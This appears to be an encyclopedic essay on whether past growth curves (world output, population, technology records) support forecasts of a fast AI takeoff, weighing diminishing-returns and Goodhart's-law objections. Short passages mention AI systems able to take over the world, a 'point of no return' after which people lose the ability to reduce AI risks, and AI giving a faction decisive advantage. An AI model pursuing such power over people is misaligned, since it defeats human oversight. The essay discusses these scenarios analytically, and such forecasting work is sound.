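# Extrapolating past growth curves to an AI takeoff, and the diminishing-returns and Goodhart-style objections

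## What is being extrapolated, and the two objections

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and forecasts of its length differ widely. There is no earlier takeoff to study, so forecasters use records of other trends: the growth of world economic output over thousands of years, the regular doubling of transistor counts on computer chips (Moore's law), the improvement of other technologies, and the evolution of brains. They fit a curve to one of these, extend it, and infer what AI will do once it takes over AI research. People disagree about whether these curves support such inferences.

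### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a speed-up. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would devise.

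In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, that the process has to repeat. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's premises imply that each system is better than the last, but not how large each step is or how long it takes. If the first machine has ability 1, the next 1.5 and the next 1.75, with each gain half the size of the one before, then every machine is better than its designer but none ever reaches 2. In an example that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers and work to double the speed of those computers. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, the model has passed through infinitely many doublings.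 Both series fit Good's description. Choosing between them requires knowing the curve that links ability to the rate of improvement, which nobody has yet observed in full.

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, though writers disagree about how much the term covers. In a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, two researchers consider whether to expect AI capabilities, which have already grown rapidly for five years, to accelerate (METR, 2026). They found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capability to AI progress, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for a process that runs without people. In the broad sense, which Ord also adopts, recursive self-improvement is AI improving the AI systems that do the next round of improvement, with or without human help. An intelligence explosion is the stronger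 case, in which the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising for a time. The METR researchers list several things that could cut an acceleration short, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The growth equation

A single equation covers most of the shapes in dispute:

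dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of whatever is growing, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p is how strongly the current level affects further growth. When A doubles, the speed of growth doubles if p is 1, rises by a factor of about 1.4 if p is 0.5, and rises by a factor of about 2.8 if p is 1.5.

Starting from A = 1 with k = 1, the equation gives these levels:

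| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The middle column shows exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time (here about 0.69). With p = 0.5, growth never stops, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With p = 1.5, each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 2. This is called hyperbolic growth, and every p above 1 produces it. As the top row shows, the three curves are almost identical early on.

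Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord is not sure that a single person working on these models expects a real quantity to get there. The claim is that a hyperbola may describe a substantial stretch of the path better than an equally simple alternative would, until something the equation omits takes over. The standard way to put a limit into the exponential case is to subtract a term that starts small:

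dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The solution is the logistic curve, or S-curve, and K is its ceiling. The second term removes one hundredth of the growth when A is one hundredth of K, so the curve looks exponential, and it removes half when A reaches half of K. Ord notes that a similar limit could slow hyperbolic growth, perhaps after it has climbed many orders of magnitude. A ceiling is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, and a sceptic who relies on a ceiling has to argue that it is near.

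### Base rates, and why returns might diminish

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in a set of past cases judged comparable, called the reference class. A couple planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by asking the builder for a schedule or by finding out how long the last twenty kitchens on their street took. The second method often does better because it ignores everything special about their kitchen. It relies on there being many kitchens that resemble one another.

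Neither condition clearly holds for a takeoff. World economic history is one candidate class. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 study Ord summarises, found that the growth rates of population and output had risen substantially over the last million years. Individual technologies form a much larger class with a different pattern. Brains are a third candidate, though they improved through natural selection rather than research. The choice of class determines much of the forecast, and the record of past cases does not settle which class AI resembles.

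Forecasters can also skip the analogies and extend AI's own curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, describes how organisations such as Epoch AI and METR track training compute (the computation used to make a model), test scores and the efficiency of algorithms, and project them forward. Forecasters can check several independent trends against one another, which is an advantage over relying on a single historical analogy. But the review finds the link between these measurable quantities and general intelligence unclear. In addition, for most of AI's history, its progress has been the work of human researchers.

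The diminishing-returns objection is that each further unit of research effort yields less improvement than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Self-improvement would therefore slow even as the AI doing it gets better. Diminishing returns lower p in the growth equation, and when p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) state that growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome the diminishing returns, so the objection depends on how large the returns to research are.

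### Goodhart's law

The other objection concerns the curves themselves and is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called "troublesome and at times unhappy". In the early 1970s other central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog entry that reads as Goodhart's own account, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any pattern seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse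 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his as the first reference to the law.

One British episode shows how such a collapse can happen. Before 1971, a cartel of the large banks pegged the interest rates on both deposits and loans. The gap between the two rates had therefore been constant for as long as anyone had data, and economists left it out of the equations they fitted to those data because a constant can't explain variation. The 1971 reform abolished the cartel. Banks then bid against each other for deposits, the gap narrowed and sometimes turned negative, and firms could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Over six months in 1973, the broad money supply grew at an annual rate of almost 30%. The old equations had fitted the earlier data well enough, but because they omitted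 the gap, they could not capture the effect of its narrowing.

Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart's point was about statistical regularities, not targets in general. His older wording is more useful for growth curves, because a growth curve is a statistical regularity whether or not anybody has made it a target. Goodhart called the law "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, and the 2018 account says that it rested on limited observation without deeper analysis. The law is a warning drawn from a handful of monetary series, and nobody has derived from it how often regularities fail.

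In a 2017 post, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. All four involve a goal somebody cares about and a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the hardest to avoid. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest proxy value also picks a lot of noise. The top-rated restaurant in a city is probably good, but probably not as good as its rating suggests.

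Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation seen over ordinary values fails at extreme ones. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, a single law holds throughout, but the observer fitted too simple a version of it, such as a straight line where the curvature was too slight to notice. In the second, the process itself changes at a boundary, as the relation between wind speed and altitude does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. More data from the ordinary range can help in the first case but may not in the second.

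Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a proxy disrupts the proxy's link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of local wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. The usual example, possibly a legend, is that British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

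*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the original law does not seem to have been about the taxonomy's regressional variant, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The criticism is fair as a matter of history, but it matters less if "Goodhart-style" is treated as a label for arguments that reach, by different routes, the conclusion that a relation may fail just where someone relies on it.

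### How the law bears on growth curves

The extremal variant applies most directly to growth curves. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection that pushes a system into unfamiliar territory, but a growing quantity gets there without selection, since a forecast of growth is by definition about values higher than any observed so far. How well a fitted curve can predict those values is partly a mathematical question. The regressional variant applies to the choice of curve. An author who looks through fifty historical series and presents the one that follows an exponential most closely has selected partly for luck, and should expect the series to follow it less closely in future.

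The causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law require someone to optimise the measure, and many people in AI do. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Developers may train on data that include the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' tastes, and the score then reflects the optimisation more than the model's ability. Tom Reed bases a forecast on this mechanism. He expects automated AI research to run short of trustworthy signals of progress, so that a data centre full of brilliant but isolated AI researchers would produce only what he calls a "Goodhart Singularity", which is far less than superintelligence in every domain.

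But optimising a proxy does not always ruin it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives formal results in which the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the error, which is the gap between the proxy and the goal. If extreme values are more common in the goal, hard optimisation of the proxy continues to deliver the goal. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. A critic who points out that laboratories train towards a benchmark therefore also has to show that extreme errors are common enough to do damage.

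Sceptics of a takeoff often use these arguments, but they also apply to forecasts of a slowdown, which are extrapolations too. Someone who measures how quickly ideas became harder to find in past decades, and concludes that self-improving AI will stall, is relying on data from years when people did nearly all the research. The supply of researchers could grow only as fast as people could train them, and the researchers' own abilities barely changed. Like the British banks' interest-rate gap, these factors hardly varied in the data, so the data cannot show what happens when they do. Measurement can also wrongly suggest a slowdown. Scores on a test marked out of 100 have to level off near 100, however fast the underlying ability is growing, so an analyst who fits an S-curve to them may have found the ceiling of the test rather than a limit on ability.

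### Four positions

Some economists and forecasters argue from the history of world output, where growth has sped up before, and see an acceleration driven by AI as a continuation of that pattern. Those who study individual technologies reply that most improved gradually, with few sudden jumps, and that AI is no exception. Others accept that AI will do AI research but think ideas will become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Still others reject extrapolating from any of these curves because whatever produced the past improvements, whether human brains or natural selection, stayed much the same throughout, whereas recursive self-improvement changes it.

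## The case from the history of economic growth

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Forecasters who expect AI to continue this acceleration disagree about its pattern. Some see a few long eras of steady growth separated by jumps, while others see a single process that has accelerated throughout.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, made the case for separate eras. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long, and fitted a combination of exponential curves to them. In each era one curve dominates and the economy grows at a steady rate. A faster curve, present all along but tiny, eventually overtakes it. His preferred fit has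 three eras:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Growth in output during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 590-fold so far |

For the era before foraging, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled roughly every 34 million years. To forecast the era after industry, he assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the three in the table. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by the size of each speed-up gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration of such a transition, output grows by a larger factor in the six years after the change becomes noticeable than it had in the previous two million years.

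Hanson attributes the jumps to ways of growing that become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Each new way of growing starts small, inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. On this view, a forecaster should look for a small sector growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years, and cited predictions that computers could replace most human labour from about the mid-2020s.

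The forecast rests on three ratios, and it is sensitive to how the curves are combined. When Hanson simply added exponentials, he needed four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. This version fits almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%), but puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. An earlier message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998), gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

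He also tested both versions on data up to 1900. The simple sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the full arrival of industry about 40 years too late. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. The preferred version has also matched later growth poorly. In that version, industry blends slowly with farming and becomes the larger contributor only in 2020. By then the economy should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years, but the latest doubling took 19 years.

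### One accelerating process

The rival view has a clearer mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or a field. If every person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population ten times as large produces ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Better technology raises output, and for most of history people turned extra output into more children rather than higher living standards, so the population grew and produced more ideas.

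The mathematics is short. Let N be population and A the level of technology, with a fixed amount of land. Output is AN^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Population expands until income per person is back at subsistence, which makes N grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. If each person's inventiveness is g, technology grows at the rate gN. Combining the two gives

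dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)] N²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, so population follows a hyperbola. Kremer also considered a version in which ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. With a plausible value for α, p falls only to about 1.67, so growth is still hyperbolic. Diminishing returns to research do not stop the acceleration as long as every improvement produces more researchers.

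In the population estimates Kremer assembled, growth was about 0.0003% a year a million years ago, 0.06% in the first century AD, 0.6% in 1800 and 2% in 1960. Between 1800 and 1960, population and its growth rate both rose a little more than threefold, much as the equation requires. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those that began with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

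Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to output, using a series that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated the gaps between curve and data as error. David Roodman instead built chance into the growth process:

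growth rate = s·Y^(p − 1) + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ accounts for wear and loss. A shock at any time changes the level of output, which in turn affects all later growth. In some simulated histories, it is as if the wheel had been invented a thousand years early and everything after it came sooner. Roodman's best estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

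Roodman then ran the model forward from 2019. Half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and other ways of selecting the data give median dates between 2041 and 2060. In the fitted model, the chance of never having an explosion is about 1 in 10^69, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make one merely possible.

Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), uses a worked example to show where the acceleration comes from. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Investment is also four times as large, so each input grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output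 rises ninefold to 36. After one more generation, output is 1,764. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output does not affect. Roodman found that when every input both contributes to output and grows through investment from it, steady growth practically never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays.

He does not believe output can become infinite, because new technology takes time to spread, people change their behaviour, and the Earth receives only so much energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He takes this as a sign that the long-run path is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, if one happens.

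### The same history, different futures

Hanson and Roodman worked from overlapping estimates of the same history, and their curves lead to very different places:

| Fit | Shape | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, preferred | three exponentials, blended | an era of doublings every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably starting within a century |
| Hanson, simple sum | four exponentials | an era of doublings every few weeks to every four years |
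| Hanson, for comparison | one hyperbola | infinite output in 2004 |
| Roodman, output | hyperbola with random shocks | infinite output, median date 2047 |
| Roodman, population | hyperbola with random shocks | infinite population, median date 2175 |

Hanson's hyperbola had an average error of 10%, far worse than his exponential models. But those models have more adjustable parameters and would be expected to fit better for that reason alone, so goodness of fit does not settle which is right. Recent growth is more informative, because a hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, whereas in Hanson's exponential models it can stay flat for a long time between transitions.

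Growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly behind the hyperbola. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives the model's forecast as a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. The fitted curve also implies growth of about 7% in 2020, but actual growth averaged under 4% from 2000 to 2019. The forecast has also moved later as data were added. The median date was 2031 when Roodman stopped his preferred series at 2000, and 2047 when he included the next 19 years.

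For the industrial revolution, Roodman's model errs in the other direction, predicting less output than there was. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even when the model is fitted to all earlier data. Three such results in a row look more like a jump than like random variation around a smooth acceleration, as Roodman concluded.

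The evidence on shape leans towards distinct eras of growth, though this is less reassuring than it sounds. On Hanson's account, growth would also look steady shortly before a transition, so steady growth today is little evidence about whether one is coming. In a comment on a later critique, Roodman pointed out that if the economy doubles in days during Hanson's next era, the era after that could arrive within days and have a doubling time of seconds, which would also amount to a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth* treats the two projections as qualitatively similar, since both imply a dramatic acceleration this century.

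A third candidate has no built-in acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given quantities of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. In the growth equation, this is p = 0. For the more distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) fits straight lines that become steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Productivity is only one component of output, so this does not directly contradict Kremer or Roodman. Still, economists looking at long-run growth have proposed values of p from 0 to 2, and only those above 1 extrapolate to an explosion. Even the additive model needs occasional breaks that raise the pace of growth, and it does not predict when the next will occur.

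### The forecast for 13 November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast has already come due. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and arrived at

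N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. This is again the growth equation with p very close to 2. The typical error was about 7%, across a period that included several technological revolutions. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator goes to zero and population goes to infinity. The decimal works out as 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. TIME reported in 1960 that he did not really believe the human race would reach infinite numbers, and Roodman reads the date as tongue in cheek.

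The three had some reason for confidence in the curve. They calculated that, using the population figures of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That percentage measures time, however, and over those years the population on the curve rises from three billion to infinity.

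For more than thirty years, population kept up with the curve. The table compares the formula with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that, in billions:

| Year | Curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, population departed from the curve around 2000. On November 13, 2026, the population was a little over eight billion.

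The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier, after peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968. By 1980 the formula required about 2.1%, but population grew at only 1.8% over the following decade. The total stayed above the curve for some years longer because it had built up a lead. Umpleby's list of follow-ups to the 1960 article includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in *Science* in 1987. It was correct about the total, but growth had begun to slow nearly twenty years earlier.

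The reason for the slowdown matters more than its date. Population growth slowed while most people were getting richer. This counts against the physics blog's suggestion that the equation lacked a limit on resources, which a logistic curve would have supplied, because growth in a logistic model slows when people run short of things. According to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation he draws on is that technology raised the value of education, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, incomes rise once technology improves faster than population can respond, and population growth falls at high incomes.

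This is a case of extremal Goodhart in which the process itself changes at a boundary. For nearly all the years in the 1960 dataset, more output had led to more people. The growth that the curve described eventually raised incomes enough to break that link, and more data from before 1900 would not have revealed the break. Anyone who predicted a slowdown from scarcity would have correctly predicted the slowdown but misidentified its cause, which matters for whether the acceleration could resume.

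### How much weight the ancient data can bear

In his 2020 review *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether past growth was hyperbolic. He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginnings of farming until the 20th century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeologists have produced newer series, some using radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population, but most do not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and the best-grounded are at least weakly in tension with it.

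Growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel argued that a one-off transition explains the rise at least as well as a long-standing trend. When he ran a regression on the population data up to 1700, the plausible range for p was about 0.8 to 1.5, which includes ordinary exponential growth. He gave this result little weight because he did not trust the data. He preferred the transition explanation partly because of the work of economic historians. Farming societies relied on muscle, wood and wind for energy, most people had no education, and organised research played almost no part in growth. He found it easy to believe that changes this large had raised the maximum growth rate once, without implying that it would rise again.

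Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether p equals 2, although lower values, such as Roodman's own estimate of 1.55, are also hyperbolic. His point about the definition is fair, but it does not fix the problems with the data, and the regression range also comfortably includes values of 1 or less.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also replied, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy. An error of 50% in the population of AD 1 would be enough to change the picture. But he argued that discarding unreliable data leaves us more uncertain and does not favour the one-off transition. In the period with better data, from about 1500, growth accelerated more or less continuously. Christiano also offered a rough check on the earlier period. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years,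 it would have grown about 13,000-fold before AD 1, far more than anyone believes, so there must have been some acceleration before industry. However, this check depends on the early population figures, which Garfinkel distrusts. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much easier to accept.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Garfinkel differed little in practice. Christiano said that historical extrapolation left him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether a takeoff is near. He thought this still mattered because many people assume that future growth will resemble that of recent decades, and the longer record doesn't justify confidence in that assumption. Garfinkel considered the two stories comparably plausible. The record is therefore good enough to rebut the claim that a large acceleration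 is unprecedented or absurd, but too poor to estimate the probability of one, let alone the date.

### Whether AI could mend the broken link

The strongest argument from economic history relies less on the growth curve than on the mechanism behind it. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson asked how likely it is that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how soon AI could raise world growth to around ten times its current rate. He had to reconcile two facts. Growth in world output accelerated over 10,000 years, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

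Kremer's loop accounts for both the earlier acceleration and its end. For most of history, societies could turn output into more labour, capital and technology. Then richer families began to have fewer children. Capital and technology kept growing, but extra output no longer led to more people who might invent things. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth exponential. Models of this kind produce faster-than-exponential growth whenever more output leads to more people, so they don't predict acceleration after about 1880, when that link had broken.

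AI might play the role in economic growth that population growth once did. If software running on chips can replace human workers, including researchers, then an economy can use its output to build more labour. The supply of this labour would not depend on how many children people want, and copying a trained system would not take twenty years, as raising a worker does. More output would again pay for more labour, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output. On this view, the population curve failed in the 20th century for a reason that does not apply to AI.

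The argument requires AI to replace people in nearly all of the work that matters, because any essential input that grows at a fixed rate can hold back the rest. Roodman compares such an input to an anchor dragging along the seabed, which slows a ship without stopping it. If production or research still needs human judgement, physical experiments or scarce materials, one of these could become the new limit. The returns to research also have to be large enough, which must be assessed using growth models of AI research rather than world history.

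Relying on the mechanism also means giving up a predicted date. Roodman's 2047 comes from fitting one equation to the whole record, including the period after the link between output and labour broke. If AI that can replace human labour restarts the acceleration, the timing depends on when such AI arrives, which cannot be inferred from historical output data. The history supports a conditional forecast that growth is likely to speed up if output can once again be turned into labour. Garfinkel's critique weakens even that forecast somewhat, since he thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation drove growth before the Industrial Revolution. But the step from AI labour to faster growth relies mainly on ordinary economic reasoning, so it could still hold if the population estimates for 5000 BC are wrong.

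### World output as a yardstick

Even a reliable forecast of output might come too late to be of much use. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that advances in AI would cause faster economic growth, so using output to predict AI is like using the trend in global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Christiano had proposed using output to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Kokotajlo thinks the more important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He sees no strong reason for that to coincide with a rise in growth.

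Economic output could lag behind AI capabilities. To transform the world economy, companies would have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and compete with established firms. The AI would also need to be cheaper than the workers it replaced. A very capable system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it could still give a political faction or an army a decisive advantage. Governments might also keep the best systems to themselves, in which case little of their effect would appear in market output.

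Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still on what looks like its old trend, and its growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone watching output alone would have noticed the shift in power a century or more late. He concedes that the analogy is far from perfect and that growth could instead rise years before any point of no return.

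The objection counts against using Roodman's curve to date transformative AI, a method that Kokotajlo calculates would give about 2037, ten years before the curve reaches infinity. It applies equally to the sceptical argument that because world growth has been flat for decades, the hyperbola is over and powerful AI must be far away. If AI capability leads output by several years, growth would stay flat until quite late in a takeoff.

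## The case from the record of individual technologies

We have only one world economy to learn from, but many technologies have long records of cost or performance, and most of them improved gradually. Christiano based the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff on this pattern. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson had already argued in 2008 that an AI revolution would unfold over decades, with each invention building on the last.

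### Christiano's gradualism

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone competing for profit will build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to make and nearly as useful. He reasoned that if a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profitably raised half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed a great deal.

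Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in the modern record. In a comment in late 2021, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, at about 30%. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme scenario his main opponent had in mind.

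Christiano had meant to set a threshold that no past period of growth had met. Kokotajlo checked one series of world output for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two, both around the time farming began to spread. The three centuries after 1300 nearly qualified too, but only because output had fallen over the previous two hundred years. Christiano accepted the correction, though he was sceptical of the ancient figures.

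Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with him and expects AI to go from modest to overwhelming with little in between. When he and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky granted that every powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical, but it was having little effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not just slightly slower at flying. No currency launched a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

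In a second conversation, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at Open Philanthropy, traced much of the disagreement to a difference between innovations and industries. Christiano agreed that new things often appear abruptly, but said that they start small and work badly, and that many people spend years improving them before they matter to the economy. The Wright Flyer was a sudden achievement, but it left the travel industry as it was. Yudkowsky thinks the first general AI will be like the Flyer, except that it will matter at once. Cotra later suggested, on Christiano's behalf, that AI has already had its first flight and that the present resembles the decades in which engineers turned aeroplanes into an industry.

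### The search for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, searched 38 trends in the history of technology, such as the span of the longest bridge and the size of the largest ship, for single steps that went far beyond the earlier trend. Its researchers measured each step in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and then rose by 50 metres at once, that would be a jump of about 50 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and treated those of more than 100 years as large.

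Ten events produced a large jump that the data clearly supported on at least one measure. Another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. The ten were:

| Event | Date | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of sending a message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of sending a message across the Atlantic |
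| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of bridge spans |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive energy for a given weight |
| First intercontinental missile | 1958 | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction |

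Most of these measures capture one feature of a technology rather than its overall value. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in the First World War, could send a projectile more than 40 kilometres up, about six times the previous record, but it achieved little as a weapon. Engineers can greatly improve a single feature if they are willing to accept higher costs or less usefulness, so Goodhart's law applies to these historical records as well as to AI benchmarks. A jump in one feature is therefore weak evidence of a jump in overall value.

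The 1919 flight shows a different way a jump can happen. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships, but none could carry enough fuel to cross the ocean without stopping. Once they could fly that far, the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped from the speed of a ship to the speed of an aeroplane, even if range and speed had both been improving steadily. AI could jump in the same way, without a sudden advance in the underlying technology, on any task where a system is useless until it can do the whole job. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument.

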